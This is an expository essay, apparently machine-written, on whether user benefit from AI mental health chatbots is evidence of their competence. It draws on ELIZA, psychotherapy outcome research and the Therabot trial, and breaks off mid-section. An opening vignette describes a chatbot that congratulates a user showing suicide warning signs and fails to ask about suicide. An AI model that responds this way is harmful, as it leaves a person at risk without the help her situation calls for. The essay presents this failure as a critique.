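# What benefit from AI mental health tools shows about their competence

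## Benefit, competence and understanding, and the inference between them

AI mental health tools are computer programs that hold conversations, usually in writing, with people who are anxious, low, lonely or otherwise in distress. Companies and university laboratories built some of them for this purpose. Others are general assistants, such as ChatGPT, that people began using for emotional support. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI (programs that compose text or images on request) turned to it for emotional support, advice on coping or similar help. Among users in severe psychological distress, the share was almost half. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that nearly all Americans who ask chatbots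 about health of any kind find the information helpful. However, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026) reports that more Americans believe chatbots hurt people who use them for social and mental health support than believe they help.

Suppose a woman who lives alone talks to a chatbot every evening after work. It answers at once, gets her sister's name right and never interrupts her. She feels heard, sleeps somewhat better and gives the app five stars. One night she writes that she has found a good home for her cat, has finally put her papers in order and feels lighter than she has in months. The chatbot congratulates her on getting so much done. A trained listener would have worried, because people who plan to end their lives sometimes give away what they care for and settle their affairs, and a sudden calm can follow the decision. The listener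 would have asked her directly whether she was thinking of suicide.

People commonly run together four claims about such a chatbot:

- She felt helped. This is reported helpfulness, and her own word settles it.
- She got better because of the tool. This is benefit, a better state than she would have reached without it. Her word cannot settle this one, because she never lived through the same months without the app.
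- The tool was skilful. Competence is skill in doing what her situation calls for, which includes noticing danger and acting on it, by some standard other than her approval.
- The tool understood her. Understanding here concerns behaviour and implies nothing about inner experience: the replies track what is true of this particular woman, and they change when the relevant facts change.

One of these claims can easily be true while another is false. The woman may feel helped by her chatbot even if her symptoms would have followed the same course without it. A program that prints a helpline number whenever the word "suicide" appears does something competent for a user in danger who types the word. But it does the same for a student writing an essay on Durkheim's study of suicide, so it understands neither of them. The woman may well have benefited from her chatbot for months, and it still has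 its five-star rating, but its reply on the night of the cat was incompetent.

Some AI mental health tools are rule-based chatbots, which choose among replies that their makers wrote in advance. Woebot, which offered exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT, a treatment that works on habits of thought and action), began as one of these. Generative tools use large language models, which compose each reply from statistical patterns in text. *A narrative review of the active ingredients in psychotherapy* (Herbener, Klincewicz and Damholdt, 2024) describes their conversation as more natural and more individual. Therabot, from Dartmouth College, is a generative tool built for treatment. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use the same kind of technology, but their makers did not design them as therapy.

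*Are Therapy Chatbots Effective for Depression and Anxiety?* (Campbell, 2025) reviewed the trials and found that most of the chatbots studied still followed CBT scripts. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) sought people who used any chatbot weekly for their mental health, and all 18 participants used general-purpose assistants. Most had started with work or school tasks and gradually moved on to personal matters. A good trial result for a scripted CBT program therefore gives such users little information about the assistants they use.

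### ELIZA

People felt heard by the first chatbot, ELIZA, even though it did not understand them. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote it in the mid-1960s. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated psychotherapists of Carl Rogers's school, who let the client lead and often repeat the client's own words.

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) explains how the program of that name produces its replies. The program scans a sentence for keywords, starts with the highest-ranked one, and tries the templates attached to it until one fits. The template cuts the sentence into pieces, and a second rule puts some of them into a stock reply. For example, "It seems that you hate me" fits a template with "you" and "me" in fixed places. The program discards the opening, keeps the words between the two pronouns, and prints "What makes you think I hate you". It would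 treat any other verb the same way. Weizenbaum compared this to a foreigner who hears "I am very unhappy these days", understands only "I am", and politely asks how long the speaker has been very unhappy. When the program finds no keyword, it prints a filler such as "Please go on" or reworks something the user typed earlier.

Weizenbaum chose psychotherapy as the setting for ELIZA because patients can take a therapist's apparent ignorance for technique. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum observed that this assumption preserves the speaker's "sense of being heard and understood", and that the speaker supplies the insight they credit to their partner.

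ELIZA's DOCTOR script built rapport even with people who knew it was a program. Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, describes how his secretary, who had watched him build it and knew it was a machine, typed a few sentences to it and then asked him to leave the room. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), quoted in Berry and Ciston (2024), he wrote that brief contact with a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The evidence for that remark is thin and mostly anecdotal. Berry and Ciston add that later writers often confuse the secretary with the "young lady" of the published sample dialogue, which differs from the archived versions and looks tidied up. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) also reject the popular picture of ELIZA as a mere pattern-matching therapist and describe a platform with a sophisticated design.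 Neither correction affects the point about rapport, since nobody disputes that DOCTOR itself was very limited.

Weizenbaum (1966) held that the crucial test of understanding is whether one can draw valid conclusions from what one hears, not whether one can continue the conversation. If a user said he was not married and later spoke of his wife, a program with some understanding would tentatively infer that he was a widower or divorced, or else confused. ELIZA discarded nearly all of its input and could not make such inferences. Present language models make them easily, so ELIZA's failings are not evidence against them. ELIZA does show that a program without understanding can leave people feeling understood, but it doesn't show whether people benefit, because Weizenbaum reported no measurements of anyone's symptoms.

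Some psychiatrists still saw ELIZA as a potential treatment. Colby, Watt and Gilbert published *A computer method of psychotherapy* (1966), a preliminary communication, in the *Journal of Nervous and Mental Disease* a month after the ELIZA paper. According to an article carried by Magzter, three psychiatrists writing in that journal foresaw a computer system that could handle "several hundred patients an hour". Weizenbaum was appalled. In a passage that Fjeldsted reproduces in the manual to a Danish version of ELIZA, he wrote that he had thought a helper must take part in the other person's experience of the problem and so come to understand it. He had not imagined that a practising psychiatrist would let "pure technique" replace this. Good results would not have changed his mind. In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, as quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, he concedes that computers may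 sometimes reach correct psychiatric judgements, but "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

### The vocabulary of therapy research

Weizenbaum believed that help requires understanding. Psychotherapy researchers have long argued over the related question of which parts of a treatment make it help, and their terms are also useful for discussing chatbots.

Specific techniques are methods that belong to one kind of therapy. A CBT therapist, for example, may have a client test a belief such as "everyone at work despises me" against evidence. Nonspecific factors, or common factors, are influences that all therapies share, such as a warm and attentive listener, a chance to unburden oneself, and the expectation of getting better. There is no agreed list of these factors. Herbener and colleagues cite a 1990 review that found 89 proposed factors in 50 publications. The most frequent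 was the relationship between client and therapist.

Researchers usually study that relationship as the alliance. *Artificial intelligence-based psychotherapy* (2025) gives the psychologist Edward Bordin's definition, in which client and therapist agree on the goals of treatment and the tasks meant to reach them, and have a bond with each other. The definition doesn't require the goals to be good, so a client and therapist can meet it while agreeing on a plan that will make the client worse.

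Testing whether a tool helps requires a comparison, because people tend to seek help when they feel worst, and many would feel better a month later anyway. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the tool, so the groups differ at the outset only by luck, and researchers compare their symptoms at the end. The meaning of any difference depends on what the control group received. With a waiting-list control, that group gets the tool only after the trial ends, so the difference includes the effects of attention, hope and having something to do, as well as any effect specific to the tool. An active control gives people another plausible activity, such as reading material or a simpler chatbot, which removes some of these shared effects from the difference.

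The effect size puts the result on a common scale:

effect size (d) = (difference between the groups' average scores) ÷ (spread of individual scores, as a standard deviation)

Trial reports also use g, which is d with a small correction for small samples. In the 2017 trial of Woebot that Herbener and colleagues describe, 70 people received either the chatbot or an e-book on depression, and after two weeks the chatbot group was doing better by d = 0.44. If individual scores on the depression questionnaire had a standard deviation of 5 points, for example, that would be a gap of 2.2 points. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average Woebot user would have ended up better off than about 67 of every 100 e-book readers. Campbell gives the conventional benchmarks of 0.2 for a small effect, 0.5 for a moderate one and 0.8 for a large one. Therabot's effects compared with a waiting list were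 mostly around 0.8. An effect size measures how much better one group did than another, but it doesn't show which ingredient of the treatment was responsible.

### Benefit as evidence of competence

An observation supports one hypothesis against another only so far as it is likelier under the one than under the other. Consider two hypotheses about the woman's chatbot. Either it is competent, or it is merely warm, meaning that it is attentive and encouraging but has no skill in noticing when encouragement is the wrong reply. In symbols, Bayes' rule gives:

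odds of competence afterwards = odds beforehand × P(observation | competent) ÷ P(observation | merely warm)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the observation does not change the odds, though it may matter for other purposes. The table works through an example that starts with even odds. All its probabilities are invented. In a crisis test, researchers send the tool messages from a simulated user in danger and score the replies.

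| Observation | Chance if competent | Chance if merely warm | Likelihood ratio | Probability of competence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users benefit | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 57% |
| Users do not benefit | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Tool passes a crisis test | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 82% |
| Tool fails a crisis test | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 11% |

Benefit raises the probability of competence only from 50% to 57%, because a merely warm tool would probably have produced benefit too. Passing the crisis test raises it to 82%. The absence of benefit is more informative than its presence, because even a merely warm tool can usually help someone. If users benefit but the tool fails the crisis test, the probability drops to 14%. This figure comes from multiplying the two likelihood ratios, which assumes that the observations are independent given the kind of tool.

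More reports of benefit do not solve this problem. Six findings of benefit would outweigh one passed crisis test if they were independent. In practice they are not, because a tool whose warmth helped one group of users will most likely help the next group in the same way. A trial against a control chatbot that is equally warm but has no therapeutic skill would give better evidence. Suppose a competent tool would win such a trial half the time and a merely warm one a tenth of the time. A win then has a likelihood ratio of 5 and raises the probability of competence to 83%. Benefit can therefore be good evidence of therapeutic skill, provided that the control group received the same warmth. It still may not be evidence of skill in a crisis, because a trial of ordinary sessions may hardly test that.

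The weak point of the argument is the 0.6 probability that warmth alone helps. Somebody who thinks it seldom does might use 0.2 instead, which would give benefit a likelihood ratio of 4 and raise the probability to 80%. The argument therefore depends on the empirical premise that attention, relationship and expectation are quite often enough to make people better.

### Whether supplying the relationship is itself the skill

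The main objection starts from the same premise. If relationship and expectation are what heal, then a tool that reliably supplies them is competent in the sense that matters, and calling it "merely warm" is misleading. If a human therapist's clients kept recovering, nobody would call her incompetent just because she could not say which of her techniques had worked. Herbener and colleagues note that well-established therapies based on quite different theories tend to have similar results, which many researchers explain by the factors the therapies share. *Artificial intelligence-based psychotherapy* goes further, treating these factors as the key elements of success and proposing that designers build them into AI tools more fully. It does not assess the competence of existing tools, but the objection follows naturally from its proposal.

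Weizenbaum himself provided a second argument for the objection in 1967, nine years before his critical book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. He argued that no two people understand each other totally, and that there is no absolutely reliable test of whether they do. People understand one another within acceptable tolerances, and what is acceptable depends on the purpose. If the purpose is to help a lonely woman get through an evening, a chatbot that gets her sister's name right and asks a sensible question about her day may understand her well enough.

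There are several reasons not to accept the objection in full. The contextual model, probably the most influential theory of common factors, attributes the effects of therapy to the real relationship, to expectations and to the healthy activities that a treatment prompts, not to warmth alone. Herbener and colleagues describe a real relationship as one in which each party perceives the other accurately. A partner who mistakes getting rid of the cat for good housekeeping does not meet that condition, so the theory that seemed to make understanding unnecessary still gives it some role. Herbener and colleagues also warn that chatbots may not work by the same causal routes as human therapists. This weakens both the case that a chatbot heals through relationship and the suspicion that its benefit must come from warmth alone.

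Vecchione and colleagues object on other grounds. They argue that care requires clinical judgement, accountability and the capacity to challenge patterns that keep distress going, and that rapport cannot replace these. A defender of the chatbots could answer that these are the duties of a licensed profession, and that nobody holds a friend or a self-help book to them. This seems a fair answer for the ordinary evenings but a poor one for the night of the cat, when the woman needed a particular question and neither affection nor hope could take its place. Such an omission would also have little effect on the average benefit. If 2 users in a trial of 200 drop such a hint and the tool misses both, the mean symptom score of the other 198 can still improve substantially.

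The objection is therefore strongest where supplying a relationship is most of the job. Researchers can study how much of the job that is by comparing human therapists, who differ both in skill and in how their clients fare. If clients of therapists rated more skilful recovered much more often, benefit would be a fair sign of skill, at least among humans. If they recovered at about the same rate, either the raters were assessing the wrong things, as the objection implies, or improvement is weak evidence of skill.

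## Psychotherapy research on what predicts improvement

To find out why some clients improve more than others, psychotherapy researchers usually measure something during treatment, such as the client's rating of the alliance or an expert's rating of the therapist's work, and compare it with the client's symptoms at the end. The comparison yields a correlation, r, which is 0 if the rating doesn't help predict who improves and 1 if it predicts improvement perfectly. Squaring r gives the share of the variance in outcomes (roughly, of the differences between clients) that is associated with the rating.

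### Alliance and outcome

Clients rate the alliance by responding to statements such as "My therapist and I respect each other". *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) pooled 295 independent samples with about 30,000 clients and found an average correlation of .278 between alliance and outcome. The alliance therefore accounts for just under 8% of the variance in outcome (.278 squared is .077). The rest reflects measurement error and other differences between clients, including how ill they were at the start and what happened in their lives during therapy.

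The correlation between the therapeutic alliance and outcome is modest but consistent. Earlier meta-analyses had put it between .21 and .29, it did not differ significantly between CBT, psychodynamic therapy and the other types, and only 2% of the samples showed a negative correlation. However, researchers measured the alliance with 39 different instruments, and even the best-established ones share less than half of their variance. The correlation was .30 when researchers measured the alliance near the end of therapy but .22 when they measured it in the first five sessions. Clients near the end already know how the therapy has turned out, so the early figure is the fairer test of prediction, and it corresponds to only about 5% of the variance in outcome. The correlation was also lower for risk behaviour (.17) than for a standard depression questionnaire (.28), although nearly all the studies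 of risk behaviour concerned substance use.

For therapy at a distance, Flückiger and colleagues found almost the same correlation, .275, in 23 samples with 1,178 clients. This shows that the correlation does not depend on therapist and client being in the same room. The studies covered treatment by internet programme, e-mail, video or telephone, most of it internet-based CBT, and they appeared before generative chatbots did. People now fill in versions of the same questionnaires about chatbots, but these studies don't show whether those scores predict anything.

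### Whether the alliance produces the improvement

A good alliance may help people get better. But people who are getting better may also think more highly of their therapist, or a third factor, such as a milder illness or a trusting temperament, may produce both the good alliance and the improvement. An experiment would normally settle this, but Flückiger and colleagues consider it impossible, on both ethical and conceptual grounds, to randomly assign clients to a good or a bad working relationship, so the evidence has to be indirect.

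One approach is to adjust for clients' characteristics at intake. In the 2018 review, 66 studies reported the correlation both with and without adjustments for such characteristics and for early changes in symptoms. The average was .25 without the adjustments and .22 with them, and the difference was not statistically significant. Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues (2020), in *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms*, found a similar result in 17 datasets with 5,350 patients. The correlation between early alliance and final symptoms was −.274 before adjusting for initial symptoms and −.219 after (negative because a better alliance went with fewer symptoms). The initial severity of the illness therefore explains part of the connection, but probably not most of it. However, researchers can only adjust for what was measured, and few clinics measure how readily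 a person trusts others.

The main purpose of the 2020 analysis was to find out which comes first. Flückiger and colleagues took the first seven sessions and compared each patient's scores with that same patient's average. This removes lasting differences between people, so a trusting temperament alone cannot produce the result. They then predicted the symptoms at the start of the next session from the alliance at the end of the present one:

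next symptoms = β₀ + β₁ × alliance now + β₂ × symptoms now + patient's own baseline + error

The coefficient β₁ measures what the alliance adds to a prediction that already includes present symptoms. It was −.065, which means that when a patient's alliance was one standard deviation better than usual for that patient, symptoms a week later were .065 of a standard deviation lower than usual. For a patient whose depression score typically varies by 4 points, that is about a quarter of a point. The effect is tiny, though statistically it was clearly different from zero.

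Symptoms also affected the alliance. Patients who arrived with worse symptoms than usual rated the alliance lower at the end of that session, with a coefficient of −.148. This is more than twice the size of the alliance's effect on symptoms, but it does not show that the alliance is mainly a result of feeling better, because the effect on the alliance was measured after about 50 minutes and the effect on symptoms after a week. Patients also supplied both ratings, so a good mood could improve both.

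Flückiger and colleagues describe the pattern as an upward spiral, which seems the most reasonable account of their data. The spiral was weaker in patients with more severe symptoms, for whom a better-than-usual session predicted a better week less strongly. If improvement strengthens the alliance, a high alliance score partly reflects benefit the client has already had, so citing good outcomes and a good alliance as separate points in a therapist's favour is to some extent counting the same benefit twice.

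### Competence and adherence

Experts can also judge the therapist directly, usually by listening to recorded sessions. They may score adherence, which is how closely the therapist follows the treatment manual, or competence, which is how skilfully the therapist delivers the treatment. A therapist who works through every step of an exercise while the client is in tears might score well on adherence and badly on competence. Competence in these studies usually means skill in one method, so it is narrower than the competence considered here for chatbots.

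Webb, DeRubeis and Barber (2010), in *Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome*, reviewed 36 studies and found that the average correlation with outcome was .02 for adherence and .07 for competence, neither significantly different from zero. One explanation they offer is that adherence and competence play little role in whether symptoms change. They caution against relying too heavily on the averages because results varied considerably between studies.

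Power, Noble and colleagues (2022), in *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes*, reviewed 62 studies and again found no significant effect of adherence. They did find a correlation of .17 between competence and outcome, but only in studies that treated every patient as an independent case. In studies that took account of which therapist each patient had, the correlation was .03 and not significant.

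Power and colleagues did find significant correlations in both kinds of study (.15 and .23) for what they call integrity, a combination of adherence, competence and keeping the treatment distinct from other therapies. They regard this as noteworthy, but it deserves little weight for now because it rests on seven samples and the original researchers did not agree on what integrity meant. Some who combined adherence and competence called the result integrity, while others did not.

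Most of this evidence comes from clinical trials and from therapists in training. Bergvall, Linde and colleagues (2024), in *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*, studied therapists at two ordinary psychiatric clinics in Stockholm. They had 29 therapists each conduct a 45-minute session with an actor who played a patient with panic attacks and depression, and independent experts scored the recordings. The average score was 40.5 out of 72, and 22 therapists reached the pass mark of 36. Of the 29, 23 then treated 85 real patients, who improved considerably on average. Neither competence nor adherence was related to improvement strongly enough to matter in practice.

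This null result is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Bergvall and colleagues acknowledge, the study was too small to detect or rule out such connections reliably. It also didn't detect an effect of the alliance, though hundreds of other studies have found one. Skill with an actor may also be a poor guide to skill with patients, since the two earlier studies that compared them found only a weak association.

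### Why the estimates differ

Older studies often measured competence and adherence badly. Power and colleagues explain that researchers in the 1980s and 1990s might count how often a therapist offered a certain kind of interpretation, or tick off techniques from a general list, whether or not the treatment called for them. Such counts would hide any effect of skill. The 2022 review's higher figure likely comes from newer studies, which use better rating scales and test treatments designed for particular disorders. The review also left out some of the studies that Webb and colleagues had included, but this does not account for the higher figure, because the correlation stayed at .17 when Power and colleagues put back two of the omitted competence results.

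The correlation between therapist competence and outcome also varies with the type of problem. Webb and colleagues found larger correlations in studies of depression, and Power and colleagues report an earlier meta-analysis of seven CBT studies in which the correlation for depression was .38. In Power and colleagues' own data, the correlation was strongest for anxiety disorders and negative for addiction. They suggest that skill may matter more in CBT because it is more demanding for the therapist, who must help the client question a belief while staying warm and collaborative.

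Another reason is that each therapist treats several patients. In a clinic where five therapists see 20 patients each, one therapist might be both skilled at CBT and unusually reassuring. An analyst who treats the 100 patients as independent cases will count her 20 good results as 20 pieces of evidence that CBT skill helps, even though they all come from one therapist and her reassuring manner may be the cause. A hierarchical analysis avoids this mistake by grouping patients by therapist and giving each therapist a separate baseline.

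The drop from .17 to .03 in the hierarchical studies is not enough to conclude that the larger figure was an illusion. The .03 comes from only 517 patients, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −.15 to .21, which includes .17. Depending on how analysts build the model, giving each therapist a baseline may also absorb part of the effect they are looking for, since skill is one of the ways therapists differ.

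Finally, trained therapists vary less in skill than people in general do. *Adherence, Competence, and Alliance as Predictors of Long-term Outcomes*, a study of CBT for anxious young people, reports average competence scores of 3.44 to 5.25 for its therapists, all above the 3 that marked minimally adequate work. Leaving bad therapists out of a sample shrinks the correlation between competence and improvement. By a standard formula, if the therapists in a study varied half as much in skill as therapists at large, an observed correlation of .17 would correspond to one of about .33 in the wider group.

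Bergvall and colleagues raise the related possibility that differences in skill matter little within a broad "good enough" range but do matter at the extremes. They cite work by Branson and colleagues in which the most competent therapists had more patients who improved and fewer who got worse, while the reverse was true for the least competent. Studies that compare adequate therapists with good ones cannot show what happens to the clients of a less than adequate helper, and a chatbot may be less than adequate in some respects even if it is fluent and kind.

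### How much an outcome reveals about skill

Suppose that two clients finish therapy and one of them has improved more. How likely is it that she also had the more competent therapy? If skill and improvement had no connection, the answer would be 50%. If they follow a bivariate normal distribution, meaning roughly that both are bell-shaped and the relation between them is a straight line with scatter, the answer is:

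probability = 1/2 + arcsin(r) ÷ π

The formula comes from geometry. Subtracting one client's scores from the other's gives a difference in competence and a difference in improvement, which also have correlation r. After rescaling, each pair of clients is a point in a round cloud, and two lines through the centre mark where each difference is zero. The lines cross at an angle of arccos(r). The client who improved more had the less competent therapy only if the point lies in one of the two opposite wedges of that angle, which together take up arccos(r) ÷ π of the cloud. The probability above is the remaining share of the cloud.

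For r = .17, the arcsine is 0.171 radians. Dividing by π gives 0.054, so the probability is about 55%.

| What researchers measured | r | Share of variance | Chance that the client who improved more had the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence, Webb and colleagues | .07 | 0.5% | 52% |
| Competence, patients treated as independent, Power and colleagues | .17 | 2.9% | 55% |
| Competence, patients grouped under therapists, Power and colleagues | .03 | 0.1% | 51% |
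| Competence, CBT for depression, cited by Power and colleagues | .38 | 14.4% | 62% |
| Alliance, Flückiger and colleagues (2018) | .278 | 7.7% | 59% |

Guessing from two clients' results which of them had the more skilful therapy is therefore only slightly more accurate than tossing a coin. With a correlation of .17, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is about 1.24, close to the invented ratio of 1.33 that made benefit such weak evidence of a chatbot's competence.

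An obvious objection is that nobody would judge a therapist by a single client. Averages over many clients cancel out much of the luck, and a chatbot may have millions of users. This is a good objection, and it is possible to work out how far it goes. Let n be the number of clients per therapist, and let c be the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from other lasting differences between therapists, such as their warmth or the severity of the cases they receive. If each therapist's competence is constant and unrelated to those other differences, then:

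correlation between competence and average outcome = r ÷ √(r² + c + (1 − r² − c) ÷ n)

With r = .17 and 50 clients per therapist, the correlation between competence and average outcome rises to .77 if therapists differ in nothing else that affects outcomes (c = 0). The therapist with the better average is then the more competent of the two about 78% of the time. If other lasting differences account for 5% of the variance, this falls to 68%, and no number of clients can raise it above 71%. Averaging over more clients reduces chance variation but not the effect of lasting differences such as warmth, and the same is true for a chatbot with a million users.

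### Whether all therapies work about equally well

In 1936, the American psychologist Saul Rosenzweig suggested that therapies with very different techniques have similar results, which would be unexpected if specific techniques caused most of the improvement. He quoted the Dodo in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, who declares after a race that everybody has won and all must have prizes. Lester Luborsky and colleagues reviewed studies comparing therapies in 1975 and reported that most had found no significant difference in results.

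Wampold, Mondin and colleagues (1997) tested the idea more strictly by including only bona fide therapies, meaning treatments that their providers seriously intended to work. This excluded sham treatments that researchers had designed to fail. The differences between the therapies clustered around zero, and even on the most generous assumptions the true difference was at most about 0.2 in effect size. The verdict has never been generally accepted, and Sanders (2026) still calls it controversial in *The Dodo Bird, The Archbishop, and The Squirrel*.

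Hans Strupp and Suzanne Hadley carried out the best-known experiment on the same question in 1979. They assigned male college students with anxiety, depression and social withdrawal either to experienced psychotherapists or to college professors with no training in therapy. They chose the professors for their reputation as warm people whom students trusted. On average, the professors' clients improved about as much as the therapists' clients, who should have improved more if technical skill matters.

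*On the Relationship Between Therapist Experience and Psychotherapy Outcome* reports that Durlak (1979) found a similar result across a broader set of comparisons. He examined over 40 studies that compared professionals with helpers who lacked graduate training, many of them students, and concluded that these helpers did at least as well as the professionals.

These results support the defenders of chatbots less than they seem to, even though an untrained professor is in some ways like a friendly chatbot. The Strupp and Hadley experiment had only about 15 clients in each group, so a real difference of half a standard deviation would reach statistical significance only about one time in four. The clients were also students with moderate problems, and the researchers had picked the professors for their understanding of others. When Strupp later compared individual cases, he found that the trained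 therapists did well with clients who could form a good relationship early on, but often failed with hostile or resistant ones. The average had concealed this difference, along with the therapists' failure to use their training where they needed it most.

### Replies to the equal-outcomes argument

Different therapies can produce equal results for different reasons. *Are All Psychotherapies Equivalent* sets out several possible explanations for the apparent ties. Besides shared factors, the outcome measures may be too crude to reveal real differences, or particular techniques may have effects within a session that disappear when researchers compare whole treatments.

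Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers made the most systematic reply in *The Role of Common Factors in Psychotherapy Outcomes* (2019). They argue that all research on how therapies work has been correlational. To show that a factor such as the alliance causes recovery, researchers would need to establish that it changes before symptoms do, that more of it brings more improvement, and that no third variable is responsible. They would also need supporting experiments and a sound theory. In their judgement, no common factor meets these requirements, and neither does any specific technique. The session-by-session analysis of 2020 has since supplied some evidence about timing, but the experiments are still missing.

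For some disorders, the choice of technique does seem to matter. One treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder is exposure with response prevention, in which a therapist may ask a client to touch a door handle and then not wash their hands. It does better in trials than relaxation training, even though both provide an attentive therapist and a reason to hope.

*Psychotherapies for Panic Disorder* (2021) reports a trial that tested the same three treatments at two American universities and found different results at each. At Cornell, 30% of patients responded to relaxation training, 65% to CBT and 71% to a psychodynamic therapy designed for panic. At Penn the figures were 63%, 60% and 48%, and the differences between them were not significant. Only the Penn results fit the Dodo bird verdict that different therapies work about equally well. Patients at Penn were more ill and far more likely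 to be taking medication, but this did not explain the discrepancy.

Harmful treatments are a more serious problem for the view that any sympathetic helper will do. After accidents and disasters, hospitals and employers used to offer psychological debriefing, in which a trained listener encouraged people to talk through what had happened and how they felt. Mayou, Ehlers and Hobbs (2000) followed up road-accident victims three years after they had been randomly assigned to receive debriefing or not. Among those most troubled by memories of the crash at the outset, the ones who were debriefed still had symptoms, while the others had recovered. Debriefing left these victims worse off than no treatment, even though it provided a listener, a plausible rationale and a chance to unburden themselves.

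Averages can hide harm of this kind. The average improvement in the Stockholm clinics was large, but Bergvall and colleagues found that 4 of the 85 patients had reliably deteriorated on at least one measure of symptoms. The average also can't show whether more skilful therapy would have prevented their deterioration.

### Outcome as a poor test of skill, or alliance as a skill

There are two ways to explain the weak connection between rated competence and improvement. One is that a client's outcome is a poor test of the therapist's skill, because so much else affects recovery that clients often stay ill with a good therapist or get well with a mediocre one.

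On the other reading, the experts scored CBT technique when the skill that matters is building an alliance. Baldwin, Wampold and Imel provided some of the best evidence for this in 2007 with data on 331 clients of 80 therapists. Therapists who formed stronger alliances on average had better results. Among clients of the same therapist, however, those with a stronger alliance did no better than the others. If the alliance reflected only the client's temperament or early improvement, stronger alliances should have gone with better results among these clients too. This suggests that some therapists are better than others at forming alliances that help.

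The word "nonspecific" has made this skill easy to overlook. Castonguay (1993) pointed out that writers use the term both for what many therapies have in common and for non-technical extras that accompany the real treatment. An ingredient can be common to all therapies without being an extra, and therapists can be good or bad at supplying it. Laska (2014) objects to two prominent researchers' claim that therapists can be trained only in the treatment method. Even advocates of technique sometimes concede the point when results go against them. Wampold and colleagues recall a trial in which 38% of couples had divorced four years after behavioural marital therapy, against 3% after an insight-oriented therapy. Neil Jacobson, a leading behavioural therapist, replied that the behavioural therapists in the trial had paid "insufficient attention to nonspecifics", which amounts to saying that they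 had done this part of the job badly.

The skill may also overlap with technical competence. In the study of anxious young people, competence correlated at .20 with clients' ratings of the alliance. Webb and colleagues found that competence predicted outcome better in studies that did not control for the alliance. This may mean the alliance inflated the apparent effect of competence. But if skilful work creates a good alliance, controlling for the alliance leaves out one of the ways skill helps.

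The second reading seems largely right for human therapists, but outcome is still a poor test of competence. Even for the alliance, of two clients, the one who improved more had the higher alliance score only 59% of the time. Neither reading extends to emergencies. The Stockholm study excluded people with acute suicidal ideation, so its outcomes could not show how the therapists would have handled them.

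Whether the second reading applies to chatbots depends on how they obtain their alliance scores. In their 2018 review, Flückiger and colleagues reproduce part of a session with an anxious man who finds his thought diary silly and wants the therapist to tell him what to do. Without insisting on the diary or dropping it, the therapist asks what exactly seems silly. The man turns out to be afraid of what an honest look at his wilder younger self might do to his settled family life. The therapist then asks whether the man's wife is reading the diary, a question that only someone who had followed what the client was saying would think to ask.

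Flückiger and colleagues stress that agreeing on goals does not mean accepting whatever the client proposes, and that a strong alliance often results from negotiation. This man might give the same rating to a chatbot that readily agreed to abandon the diary, because the questionnaire measures whether they agree, not how they reached agreement. To tell the difference, somebody has to read the conversation, as researchers do when they apply therapists' competence scales to chatbots.

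## Randomised trials of therapy chatbots

Symptom scores from a well-run randomised trial are enough to show that a chatbot helps, so nobody has to read the conversations. Whether the trial also shows anything about the chatbot's skill depends on what the comparison group received.

### The Therabot trial

Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College published the best-known trial of a generative therapy chatbot in March 2025. Their 210 participants were adults from across the United States who had clinically significant depression or generalised anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. Many had more than one of these problems. The researchers randomly assigned 106 participants to the chatbot, Therabot, and 104 to a waiting list.

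The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a review of the published paper, describes a treatment in which the Therabot app prompted users every day for four weeks to start a conversation, then left them to use it as they liked for another four. The developers had trained the model further on dialogues that experts had selected, and its approach came from newer forms of CBT. The model received the earlier conversation with each new message, so its replies could take account of what the user had already said. Staff checked every reply after it was sent and contacted the user if it was inappropriate. On average, users sent 260 messages and talked to Therabot on 24 days.

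Heinz and colleagues measured depression with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire about nine symptoms, scored from 0 to 27. After four weeks, the average score had fallen by 6.13 points in the Therabot group and by 2.63 on the waiting list. After eight weeks, the falls were 7.93 and 4.22. A fall of 5 points or more counts as clinically meaningful. The Therabot group also did better on anxiety (d = 0.84 after four weeks and 0.79 after eight) and on concern about weight (d = 0.82 and 0.63).

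These effects are large but imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for weight concerns at eight weeks runs from 0.07, almost no effect, to 1.18, a very large one. But only seven people dropped out, which is unusually few for an app trial, so missing data is unlikely to explain the results.

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reported that users of the chatbot Therabot had average falls of 51% in depression symptoms and 31% in anxiety symptoms. These percentages compare users with themselves before the trial, and they overstate Therabot's benefit because people on the waiting list also improved. At eight weeks, depression scores had fallen by an average of 7.93 points in the Therabot group and 4.22 points on the waiting list, so more than half (53%) of the users' improvement would probably have happened without Therabot.

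The Mental Elf points out other weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and about 27% were already receiving other treatment. The volunteers were probably more open to AI than most people, and about 60% had a university degree. Still, the trial is good evidence that Therabot benefits people like these. Those who got it were better off after eight weeks than they would have been if they had kept waiting.

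### What a waiting-list comparison includes

The difference between Therabot and a waiting list has many possible sources. To a first approximation they add up:

difference = prompts and attention + expectation + practice of techniques + warmth + fit of the replies to the user

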